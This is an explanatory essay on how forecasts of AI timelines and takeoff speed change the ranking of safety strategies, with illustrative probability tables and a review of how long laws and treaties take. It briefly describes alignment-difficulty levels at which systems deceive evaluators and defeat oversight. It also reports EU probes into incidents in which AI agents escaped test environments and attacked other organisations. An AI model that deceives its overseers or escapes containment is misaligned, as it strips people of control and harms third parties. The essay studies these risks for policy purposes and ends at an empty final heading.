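# How assumptions about AI timelines and takeoff speed change which path to safe advanced AI looks best

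## Timelines, takeoff speed and what a ranking of paths measures

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe, including laws and treaties, a halt to building stronger systems, patient testing and repair of each new model, and stricter decisions inside the few leading companies. People often rank these options in opposite orders, partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, how far to trust governments, and how much time remains. Countries usually need years to negotiate a treaty, whereas a company can stop its own training run within a day. Someone who expects decades of gradual progress therefore has reason to work on a treaty, while someone who expects two or three years may well look to the companies first.

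Beliefs about timelines seem to change practical advice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND overview that language models largely drafted and people then checked. It describes 2024 wargames about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across most kinds of work. Participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from lead time alone.

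### Two stretches of time

Writers who discuss how much time remains often conflate two periods. The timeline is the time from now until AI systems can do all of AI research and development without human help. The takeoff is the period from that point until AI far exceeds the best humans in every field, a level that most writers call superintelligence. Either can be long while the other is short. Human researchers and ordinary institutions have the whole timeline to prepare. During the takeoff, they have to respond while AI does the research and the systems they want to control keep changing.

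Eli Lifland, one of the builders of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress, has published a forecast of each. In December 2025 he gave even odds that an "Automated Coder" would exist by the middle of 2032, with a one-in-ten chance of its arriving by mid-2027 and a one-in-ten chance of its taking until 2085 or longer. For the next stretch, he put the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%. (The group has since moved its dates earlier: in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the builders, went from late 2029 to mid-2028.)

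Neither forecast measures exactly the quantity defined above. An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, but people still decide which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. AI Futures Project calls that skill research taste, and calls a system that matches the best human at it a Superhuman AI Researcher. AI can do all of the research only at that later milestone. Lifland's 2032 date therefore falls before the end of the timeline. His takeoff odds also count from the earlier milestone, so the same takeoff would be shorter if counted from the Superhuman AI Researcher.

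Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured takeoff differently, from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months to years, and slow if it took decades to centuries, so an eight-month takeoff would be moderate. Judging by Lifland's odds, the main dispute now seems to be between months and years, so it is more useful to call a takeoff fast if it lasts from weeks to about a year, and slow if it lasts several years or more. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic definition in 2018, under which a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles its output over four years before it first doubles its output in one. Sarma and colleagues point out that the capability and economic measures can give different results. If a company's systems improve very quickly in the laboratory before it releases them, takeoff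 is fast by Bostrom's measure while economic output hardly changes, and regulators outside the company see little of what is happening.

The choice of end point can matter as much for the timeline. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

The length of the takeoff is hard to predict because it depends on a feedback loop. AI that speeds up AI research helps to produce better AI, which speeds up research further, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. One way to express this balance is to compare how long each doubling of the research speed-up takes with how long the previous one took. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. With a ratio of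 1.2, they take about 13 years. Both ratios come from AI Futures Project. The first was the middle setting in its earlier model, and the second is the middle result in its newer model when better research taste is the only driver. Results in the newer model vary widely under that condition. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and the ratio is 0.7 or lower in 17%. The 19-month and 13-year figures leave out growth in computing power, which would shorten the slow case.

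Timelines and takeoff speed are separate, but they may not be independent. The share of simulations with a ratio below 0.7 rises from 17% overall to 35% among those in which AI takes over coding as early as 2027, because some of the same settings speed up progress both before and after that point. Kokotajlo doubts that the link holds, arguing that if automation comes late, so much computing power may have accumulated by then that takeoff would be extremely fast. "Short timelines" is therefore a poor shorthand for "fast takeoff", and anyone making an argument about paths has to state which of the two it relies on.

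### The paths

A path is a development or course of action that could remove most of the catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Six come up again and again:

- Laws and treaties. Governments bind AI developers by law, and agree with other governments on common limits and ways to check them.
- A pause. Developers stop increasing the capability of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, while safety research continues. One country or company may do this alone, or rivals may do it together.
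- Iterative alignment. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals that do not conflict with human ones. In the iterative version, developers train a model, test it, find its failures, fix them and repeat.
- Company action. A leading developer uses its own authority, for instance to stop a training run or withhold a finished model.
- A state-led race. A government drives a national project to reach superintelligence before its rivals, in the hope that a safe lead will let it proceed with care or restrain others.
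- Alignment turning out easy. Ordinary training happens to give powerful systems acceptable goals, and nobody has to do anything exceptional.

Lists of this kind tend to collect whatever proposals are in circulation. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use a more systematic method in *AI Survival Stories*. They start with an argument for doom that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and each way for a premise to be false is a "survival story". The first premise is false if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second is false if powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment) or if people can reliably detect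 and disable the ones that do (oversight). *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a published reply, describes this method as a reversal of the usual debate, because the three philosophers assume destruction and then ask what would prevent it.

The division by premise covers every case, but the further division into four is looser. Cappelen and colleagues have to force unusual cases into it, such as repeated good luck or a lasting stand-off among hostile AI systems.

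The six paths do not match the four stories one to one. A treaty could bring about a cultural plateau, or it could support oversight by forcing developers to monitor their systems. Iterative alignment and easy alignment lead to the same story, one through work and the other through luck. A pause of a few years leads to none of the four by itself, because a cultural plateau requires a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years. A shorter halt helps only through the alignment or oversight work that people do in the meantime. A state-led race and company action also depend on that work, since the winner of a race still needs systems that will not turn on it. Several of these paths are therefore ways to gain time or position for another path, and they are worth little if that other path fails.

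The philosophers treat their stories as layers of protection, only one of which has to hold. The chance of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. They imagine an "alignment fan" who gives the technical plateau a 10% chance of success, the cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

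Such numbers are not a ranking of the paths. Oversight gets 0.4 and a ban gets 0.2, but the 0.4 applies only in worlds where both plateaus and alignment have already failed. Multiplying out the same estimates reverses the order, with an 18% chance that a ban is the layer that saves humanity and a 14.4% chance that oversight is.

The figures are samples chosen to show the method, and critics dispute the arguments behind them. Rory Svarc, in a reply that defends alignment, asks whether the challenges to each story make high confidence in it unreasonable. Cappelen and colleagues answer in part that they have in mind failures over thousands of years. This matters when applying their numbers to the two or three decades that most strategy debates concern, because a small yearly risk may be tolerable over that period yet add up to near-certain disaster over millennia.

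### Three orders for the same paths

A ranking can order paths by how likely they are to happen, how likely they are to work once in place, or how valuable extra effort on them would be. These orderings can differ widely. A global halt to frontier AI, for example, may be the most effective path once in place but also the least likely to happen. Cappelen and colleagues note that a ban avoids the difficulties of alignment and oversight because the dangerous systems are never built. But decision-makers would first have to agree that the danger is real and that it outweighs large commercial and military rewards. They would also have to trust one another, since each developer keeps most of the gains from going ahead and spreads the risk over everyone.

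The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The last column shows how much the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise if a funder spent the same additional sum on each path.

| Path | Chance it happens | Chance it works once in place | Gain from the same extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | 5% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Iterative alignment | 70% | 50% | 1.4 points |
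| Company action | 60% | 20% | 2.4 points |

A different path ranks first in each column. The gains are based on guesses that the money raises the chance of a halt from 5% to 7%, the reliability of iterative alignment from 50% to 52%, and that of company action from 20% to 24%. The order depends on these guesses, so if the money raised the chance of a halt to 9% instead, the gain would be 3.6 points and a halt would move from second place to first. Two people can agree on the first two columns and still recommend different work if they disagree about how far a campaign can move governments or how much a few more engineers can improve a company's safeguards. The philosophers likewise conclude, in general terms, that the best strategy depends on how likely each story is and how much people can change that likelihood.

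Even "works once in place" is ambiguous. If a halt collapses after three years, some people will say it was in place and then failed, while others will say it never properly happened. Advocates who define a halt as permanent will rate it as highly effective and very unlikely, while those who don't will rate it as less effective and easier to achieve.

The table also considers each path in isolation. If iterative alignment would succeed anyway in 35% of cases (0.7 × 0.5), roughly a third of the benefit from a more likely halt falls in cases where a halt wasn't needed. Effort on one path can also harm another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that anyone should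 let accidents happen, since preventing one spares its victims and may barely affect the odds of a ban. But they think that people who are relying on a ban should prepare to use accidents and near-accidents to win support for it.

Assumptions about time affect the columns differently. A short timeline mostly lowers the chance that governments agree on a halt before they need one, and has much less effect on how well the halt works once agreed. A fast takeoff matters more for whether repeated testing works, because developers have fewer rounds in which to find and fix a failure before the next, stronger system arrives. Company action needs less preparation than a halt or repeated testing, so a short timeline hinders it less.

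## How the order of the paths reverses

A change of forecast can change the order of the paths, because a short timeline lowers the odds of some much more than others. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) compared three broad strategies and judged which looks best for each combination of how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Their map of the results is based on their own judgement, not a model or survey, so their reasons for each region matter more than its exact borders.

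### Three strategies and two unknowns

Cooperative Development is the closest of the three to what Western governments were already doing in 2024. It uses national laws and international agreements to keep trustworthy developers ahead of reckless ones. The trustworthy developers use their lead to build protective technology, such as better cyberdefence, defences against engineered diseases, and tools for checking whether an AI system is aligned. Supporters of this strategy expect dangerous AI to spread eventually, and want society to have adopted the defences by then.

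Under Strategic Advantage, the United States, alone or with allies, takes over its AI companies, formally or in effect, and tries to build aligned transformative AI before anyone else. It then uses its dominant position to stop others from building dangerous systems. Katzke does not advocate this state-led race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions that motivate such a race also make it extremely dangerous.

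Under a Global Moratorium, governments everywhere halt or greatly slow AI development above a certain level of capability, mainly by controlling advanced chips and large training runs. Its supporters intend it to be temporary. *A Narrow Path*, one plan that SammyDMartin and colleagues cite, proposes 20 years. Another plan would start the halt only when AI crosses an agreed danger threshold.

Only the race and the moratorium correspond to single paths. Cooperative Development combines three paths (laws and treaties, iterative alignment, and safety-minded decisions inside companies), so the map cannot show whether a shortage of time affects them differently.

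For the first unknown, SammyDMartin and colleagues measure the time until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any task of economic or scientific value. Those tasks include AI research, so AI would reach this point at or after the end of the timeline defined earlier. They call less than five years short, five to 20 years medium, and more than 20 years long.

For the second, they use a ten-level scale. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that expands on a thread by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, defines each level by the technique that would be just sufficient to align transformative AI:

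- At level 1, ordinary training is enough. At level 2, developers also have to train the system on human ratings of its behaviour, and at level 3 they have to add ratings generated by AI to cover cases that people miss.
- From level 4, good behaviour in front of human evaluators stops being adequate evidence, because a system that understands its situation has probably learned to show them what they want to see. Developers then need AI help to supervise AI (levels 4 and 5) and tools for inspecting a system's internal workings (level 6). At level 7 systems routinely defeat even these methods, and researchers have to run risky experiments on contained systems to learn why.
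- At level 8, the problems emerge too suddenly for experiments to help, or only after release, so researchers need to have worked out the theory in advance. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. At level 10, alignment is impossible.

The levels rank difficulty but don't measure how far apart they are, and the essay suggests that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large. SammyDMartin and colleagues treat levels 1 to 3 as easy, 4 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as very hard, although one passage counts level 4 as easy. The table groups their stated preferences by region.

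| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely short (their example is 2027) | Possibly Global Moratorium | Possibly Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium |
| Short (under 5 years) | Strategic Advantage | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium |
| Medium (5 to 20 years) | Cooperative Development | Stricter Cooperative Development, or Strategic Advantage | Global Moratorium |
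| Long (over 20 years) | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

Long timelines favour Cooperative Development however hard it is to make AI safe. Governments have time to write rules, see how they work and revise them, and researchers may discover safer kinds of AI even if nobody can make the present kind safe. Extra years also help defenders more than attackers, because better cybersecurity protects a society only after most of its members adopt it, while a single attacker can act as soon as the technology works. On very short timelines, SammyDMartin and colleagues rule the strategy out because they think the incentives to race or to break agreements would be too strong.

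Strategic Advantage looks better on short timelines partly because it does less harm there. A national race speeds up AI development, which does much more harm if dangerous systems were otherwise 30 years away than if they were three years away. A central project can also change course quickly and add safety work without waiting for a regulator to require it. For that reason, SammyDMartin and colleagues extend the strategy to longer timelines at levels 5 and 6, where they doubt that regulation could make companies rigorous enough. They write in one place that the strategy looks better in this region as alignment gets harder, and in another that it looks better as alignment gets easier. The two statements are consistent if its appeal peaks at moderate difficulty and then falls sharply.

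Two separate arguments support a moratorium. If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who wins the race, because the winner loses control of the AI too. If transformative AI is only two or three years away, a moratorium is useful even if alignment is easy, because criminals and hostile states could misuse the technology before society adapts.

At the hard end of the scale, forecasts about time make less difference to the choice of strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, treats alignment as a hard technical problem, expects AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive within years or decades, and concludes that humanity needs the ability to slow or halt development. Someone who accepts those premises might work faster after hearing a shorter forecast, but would probably do the same work. SammyDMartin and colleagues disagree only if timelines are longer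 than 20 years, in which case they think preparing a moratorium now could waste political support that its advocates will need later.

### What the map leaves out

The top row of the table looks odd because a global moratorium requires the consent of every leading AI power, yet the map favours it most broadly where governments would have the least time to negotiate one. SammyDMartin and colleagues get this result because they assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle. They also assume a reader who starts out roughly indifferent between the three, which they admit is unrealistic.

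They assess separately how likely advocates are to persuade governments, so the map ranks strategies only by how well they would work once in place. Advocates of Cooperative Development are the most likely to succeed, because governments had already created AI safety institutes and reporting requirements. Strategic Advantage comes second, because the United States was investing in domestic chip production and scrutinizing AI companies more closely on security grounds. The moratorium comes last, because proposals for one had attracted attention but made little progress in legislatures.

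Failed campaigns can also do damage. If a moratorium slows cautious developers but not reckless ones, the cautious ones lose the lead that both other strategies depend on. SammyDMartin and colleagues think this could be much worse than never attempting a moratorium.

Each cell of the map gives the best strategy for someone who knows they are in that cell. Suppose a government expects transformative AI in ten years and thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy and a 30% chance that it is very hard. The map's best strategy for the more likely cell is Cooperative Development. But if the government chooses it and alignment is very hard, the result could be extinction, whereas an unnecessary moratorium would mostly delay the benefits of AI. Choosing the strategy for the more likely cell ignores this difference in stakes.

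Takeoff speed has no separate axis. SammyDMartin and colleagues assume that longer timelines generally mean slower takeoffs, because a longer route from today's systems implies a more gradual climb. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* claims the opposite, that a slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. Kokotajlo's point that computing power accumulates during a long wait supports this. If they are right, people on a short timeline lose years of preparation but get some time back during the takeoff, when time is more valuable according to that essay.

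The moratorium shows why using one axis for both quantities is risky. A fast takeoff makes a moratorium more necessary but gives governments less time to agree on it, which SammyDMartin and colleagues call "somewhat paradoxical". They think a moratorium is most achievable either as a precaution during a slow takeoff or as an emergency response to a fast one whose dangers are obvious to every major power.

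Takeoff speed also affects how much each additional researcher contributes. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* compares the two cases. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in weaker systems, and companies put a lot of effort into fixing them. Researchers who worry about catastrophe should then look for the problems that companies will neglect. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so those researchers have to do most of the alignment work themselves. A slow takeoff could therefore make iterative alignment more likely to succeed while lowering the value of one more person doing the standard version of it.

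### The arithmetic of a reversal

To rank paths without knowing which scenario is true, a planner needs three numbers for each scenario: how likely the scenario is, how likely the path is to be ready in time, and how likely it is to work if it is ready. Multiplying the three for each scenario and adding up the results gives the path's overall chance of success:

chance of success = sum over all scenarios of (chance of the scenario × chance the path is ready in time × chance it works if ready)

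"Ready in time" means in place before the dangerous systems exist. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes about AI risk in a personal capacity, uses the same kind of average. He multiplies the probability of each version of the alignment problem by the chance of avoiding failure in that version, then adds up the products. His versions differ in how hard the problem is, whereas the scenarios here differ in how much time there is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same approach to timelines, weighting a strategy's expected impact under each timeline by that timeline's probability.

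The following example uses only invented figures to compare three paths in two scenarios. The paths are an international agreement that limits frontier AI, iterative alignment, and company action. In the short scenario, AI takes over AI research within a few years and takeoff is fast. In the long scenario, both the takeover of research and the takeoff take much longer.

| Path | Short and fast scenario (ready × works) | Long and slow scenario (ready × works) |
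|---|---|---|
| International agreement | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Iterative alignment | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Company action | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |

Only the chance of being ready differs between the scenarios. In the short scenario, it is 12 times lower for the agreement and a little under three times lower for iterative alignment. It stays the same for company action, assuming that the obstacle is a company's willingness to act and that extra years do not make it more willing. As a result, company action ranks first in the short scenario and the agreement ranks last, even though the agreement is the most reliable path once in place and company action is the least.

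Let w be the probability of the short scenario, so that the long one has probability 1 − w. The overall chances of success are then:

- International agreement: 0.04w + 0.48(1 − w) = 0.48 − 0.44w
- Iterative alignment: 0.15w + 0.40(1 − w) = 0.40 − 0.25w
- Company action: 0.20, whatever the value of w

The order changes wherever two of these chances are equal, which happens at w = 0.42, 0.64 and 0.80.

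| Probability of the short scenario | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | International agreement | Iterative alignment | Company action |
| 0.42 to 0.64 | Iterative alignment | International agreement | Company action |
| 0.64 to 0.80 | Iterative alignment | Company action | International agreement |
| Above 0.80 | Company action | Iterative alignment | International agreement |

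Two people can accept every entry in the first of these tables and still rank the paths in opposite orders. If one gives the short scenario a probability of 0.35, she gets 33% for the agreement, 31% for iterative alignment and 20% for company action. If the other gives it 0.85, he gets 11%, 19% and 20%, in the same order. They disagree only about how likely the short scenario is, so they could argue for a long time about whether treaties work or whether companies deserve trust without finding the source of their disagreement.

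In each person's ranking, only about one percentage point separates first place from second, so a small change in the entries could swap them. Undoing the agreement's fall from 33% to 11% would take a much larger change.

When w is between 0.42 and 0.80, iterative alignment leads, although it is only second best in each scenario. A path that does reasonably well in both scenarios can beat one that does very well in one and badly in the other. Planning around the most likely scenario can therefore lead to a poor choice. At w = 0.6, for example, the short scenario is more likely, and company action is the best path for it. But averaged over both scenarios, company action comes last with 20%, behind the agreement with 22% and iterative alignment with 25%.

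When one path leads in the long scenario and another leads in the short one, the break-even value of w is the first path's lead divided by the sum of the two leads. The agreement leads company action by 0.28 in the long scenario and trails it by 0.16 in the short one, so the break-even value is 0.28 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.64. If one path leads in both scenarios, it ranks higher at every value of w.

Modest changes to the entries can remove parts of the reversal. If governments have a 50% chance of completing an agreement in the long scenario instead of 60%, the agreement's figure there drops to 0.40, the same as iterative alignment's. Iterative alignment then does better at every value of w above zero. Someone who is pessimistic about diplomacy even over several decades can therefore reject the agreement without a view on timelines.

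Takeoff speed could matter just as much. The example gives iterative alignment a 50% chance of working in both scenarios, although a fast takeoff would probably lower it. If that chance were 25% in the short scenario, the path's overall figure there would fall from 0.15 to 0.075, and iterative alignment would no longer rank first at any value of w. The agreement would rank first for w up to 0.64 and company action above that, leaving no safe middle choice for people who are unsure.

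### Paths that help one another, and a pause that adds time

The formula treats each path as though it had to succeed alone. In Carlsmith's picture, the paths are connected because every developer has to keep the most powerful system it has built less powerful than the most powerful one it could build safely. Safety research raises that safe limit, and risk evaluation shows the developer roughly where it is. Restraint keeps the developer from crossing the limit before the research catches up. Without restraint, even a company with excellent tests will cross the limit knowingly. Restraint also depends on good tests, because a company that is willing to stop has to know when to do so.

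This kind of help can change the ranking. Suppose iterative alignment works 70% of the time instead of 50% when companies are willing to halt a training run and fix the problems that tests reveal. With such companies, its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the short scenario and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 in the long one. Iterative alignment then ranks first at every value of w, even though company action, judged only by its own figures, ranks last whenever w is below 0.64. A funder who looked only at those figures could easily drop the company work that makes iterative alignment more likely to succeed.

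AI systems could also help negotiate, monitor and enforce a pause. Carlsmith lists such systems as one intermediate goal, which would mean that progress on alignment makes an agreement easier to reach. He doubts they would achieve much if the main obstacle is political will, since governments may already have the technical means to halt frontier AI.

The formula also takes w as fixed, but the purpose of a pause is to give people more time. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment research, so extra time helps even after people have handed over the work. In the example, a pause that begins early enough could turn the short scenario into the long one. If the person who puts w at 0.85 believes there is a 20% chance of such a pause, her effective probability of the short scenario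 falls to 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and iterative alignment replaces company action as her first choice. The chance of a pause would have to be slightly more than 50% for the agreement to come first.

A table that gives a pause its own row will therefore tend to understate its value. The same reasoning can also overstate it. A single developer can slow down without falling behind only while its lead lasts, which, as Carlsmith notes, might not be long if everyone is racing. A longer pause needs rivals to join in, so it depends on much the same diplomacy as the agreement, which had only a 5% chance of being ready in the short scenario. An indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development could also block the alignment research that the extra time was meant for.

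Added years also don't guarantee a slow takeoff. SammyDMartin and colleagues warn that if chips keep improving while frontier research stops, developers could progress very rapidly once the moratorium ends, because they would be running new algorithms on much faster hardware. This build-up is called an overhang. The pause would then have produced a long timeline with a fast takeoff, a case the example doesn't include. Governments would have had years to negotiate, but developers would still have little time to test and repair each new system.

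## Laws and treaties: how long each step takes

In the worked example above, governments had a 5% chance of completing an international agreement in the short scenario and a 60% chance in the long one. Both figures are illustrative, but the dates of real laws and treaties help show whether such a gap is plausible. A government that wants to limit a dangerous technology has to recognise the problem, draft a rule, pass it, set up a body to check compliance, and enforce the rule. The steps after passage can take almost as long as passing the rule, and a law does little to prevent a catastrophe until a regulator can enforce it.

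### From proposal to enforcement

The European Union has taken its AI Act through nearly all of these steps.

| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, from the first policy paper to the formal proposal | February 2020 to April 2021 | 1 year 2 months |
| Passing, until the Act entered into force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Building the regulator and giving companies time to comply | August 2024 to August 2026 | 2 years |
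| Enforcing, until the first formal case | August 2026 to December 2026 or January 2027 | 4 to 5 months (expected) |

The third row covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Those powers arrived five years and three months after the proposal. The rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, are taking longer. The EU has postponed some from August 2026 to December 2027 and others from August 2027 to August 2028, so the last will apply more than seven years after the proposal.

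The 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them because ChatGPT was released during the negotiations. A faster process could easily have produced a law that did not cover the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

Enforcement began promptly but has moved in small steps. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that enforcement always starts with such requests. She also admits that the Commission learned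 of some incidents from the press, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

The Commission plans to take the next step, opening formal proceedings, in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It may then have to argue that the Act applies, because the law exempts some research activities and the agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, while Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. After more than five years of work, the EU has strong powers, but it is still unsettled whether they cover the first serious case.

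American states have moved faster with narrower laws, though they cannot negotiate limits with China. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027, a year and a half after the vote. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the audits it requires do not start until 2028. Auditors probably need that time as much as the companies do, since few organisations have ever audited a frontier developer.

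### Treaties with long preparations and short endings

The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests is the usual example of fast diplomacy. Talks on ending tests began in May 1955 and stalled over verification. The Soviet Union feared that on-site inspections would lead to spying and reveal how much it had exaggerated its arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Khrushchev, resumed the discussion in private letters. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty in 12 days. It entered into force on 10 October, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

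The negotiators could work that fast because eight years of talks had shown them where they disagreed, and because they left the disputed part out. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, which removed the need for on-site inspections. The Arms Control Association notes that underground testing continued for another three decades. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.

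A limit on frontier AI training looks hard to verify from outside. Rivals can see a large data centre from space but not what its chips are computing, so they would probably want inspectors or monitoring equipment inside. An agreement that covered only what outsiders can already observe might be reached quickly, but it could leave most of the danger in place.

Two other treaties that AI policy writers often cite took similarly long to prepare. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most countries never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

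| Treaty | Starting point | Signed | In force | Start to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Talks begin, May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 8 years 5 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN resolution calls for a treaty, December 1961 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | First scientific warning, June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14 years 6 months |

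The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors. The agency that would employ them had existed since 1957, but its board did not settle the model inspection agreement until 1971, a year after the treaty entered into force. In March 1985, governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Talks on binding limits began in December 1986 and took only nine months, but the first version only required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals. Over the following five years, governments strengthened this to a full phase-out.

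Treaties usually take effect some time after they are signed. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists how long 50 treaties took to go from agreement to entry into force. The median was 3.56 years for the 29 treaties on intellectual property and 1.86 years for the other 21. The test ban treaty took two months because it needed only three ratifications. An AI treaty between a few leading powers could also need few ratifications and take effect quickly.

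The closest AI precedent is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. Governments negotiated it for about two years before it opened for signature in September 2024, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). It binds the countries that ratify it, but it covers human rights and democracy rather than how capable AI systems may become. Countries give up much less by signing it than they would by agreeing to stop building stronger systems.

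These durations come only from agreements that governments reached. Failed negotiations have no completion date, so the averages leave them out and probably understate how long a government should expect to wait.

### Two years against fifteen

The table below starts the clock in December 2026 and assumes that new laws and treaties take as long as the earlier ones did.

| Measure | Two-year timeline (to December 2028) | Fifteen-year timeline (to December 2041) |
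|---|---|---|
| EU and state laws already passed | In force, with Illinois's audits in their first year | In force, with time for several revisions |
| New law at the pace of the AI Act | Still a draft | Enforceable in 2032, with time for a second law |
| Treaty at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Still under discussion | In force in 2035, with inspection rules about a year later |
| Narrow treaty after a crisis | Possible if earlier talks have prepared it | Possible, with time to extend it |

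The European Parliament had not yet adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act two years after the Commission proposed it, and neither superpower had submitted a draft treaty two years after the UN resolution on non-proliferation. People who expect advanced AI in two years can therefore count on little beyond existing laws and measures that existing agencies can enforce.

Tighter American controls on chip exports are one such measure. The Commerce Department already runs the licensing system, so Congress would not have to create a regulator. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in both parties to attach new chip restrictions to the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

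Fifteen years is enough for most of these processes, though the margin can be small. If the first scientific warning came today and a treaty followed at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, it would enter into force in mid-2041. Scientists have been warning about AI for years, which helps, but the leading governments still disagree about how serious the danger is. Some governance researchers also doubt that extra years would change much, because governments may be just as slow and distracted in 2040 as they are now.

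Takeoff can extend these deadlines. A two-year timeline followed by a four-year takeoff leaves six years before superintelligence. Governments would still have to act sooner, because dangerous systems could appear well before superintelligence.

### Advice for before and after 2030

One strategist turned this reasoning into recommendations around the time of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, taking 2030 as the dividing line. If AGI arrives before then, he thought there was a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect. By a strong measure he meant something like forcing developers to isolate their most advanced models during training. He expected AGI to come from one of fewer than 15 companies that were already trying to build it, and recommended the following:

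- Encourage a security mindset inside those companies and work on how they govern themselves.
- Recruit senior researchers and highly motivated young people who can contribute within a few years.
- Be wary of plans that need many actors to coordinate, or start on them at once.
- Tolerate riskier strategies, since there is no time to wait for slow and safe ones.
- Avoid publicising the danger widely, because governments might notice mainly how powerful AGI would be and join the race.

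If AGI arrived after 2030, he expected many more companies and some governments to be involved, and thought China was more likely to lead. Persuading companies one at a time would then achieve less. He recommended training newcomers whose best work might be a decade away, building a safety community in China, and working with national governments.

He gave most of these recommendations a percentage, such as 75% for company governance before 2030 and 65% for work with national governments after it. These are his confidence levels that the work suits one period better than the other. They are not chances of success, so they don't rank the paths within a period.

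Four years later, part of his reasoning has held up, as no national government has imposed a measure as strong as the one he described. But he expected the necessary shift in American public opinion to take more than seven years, and much of it has already happened. He advised against publicity only while governments knew little about AGI, which is no longer the case. Critics objected that companies seldom accept costly safety measures unless a state requires them. If they are right, work on company governance depends on the government policy that he expected to arrive too late.

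### What a slow takeoff adds

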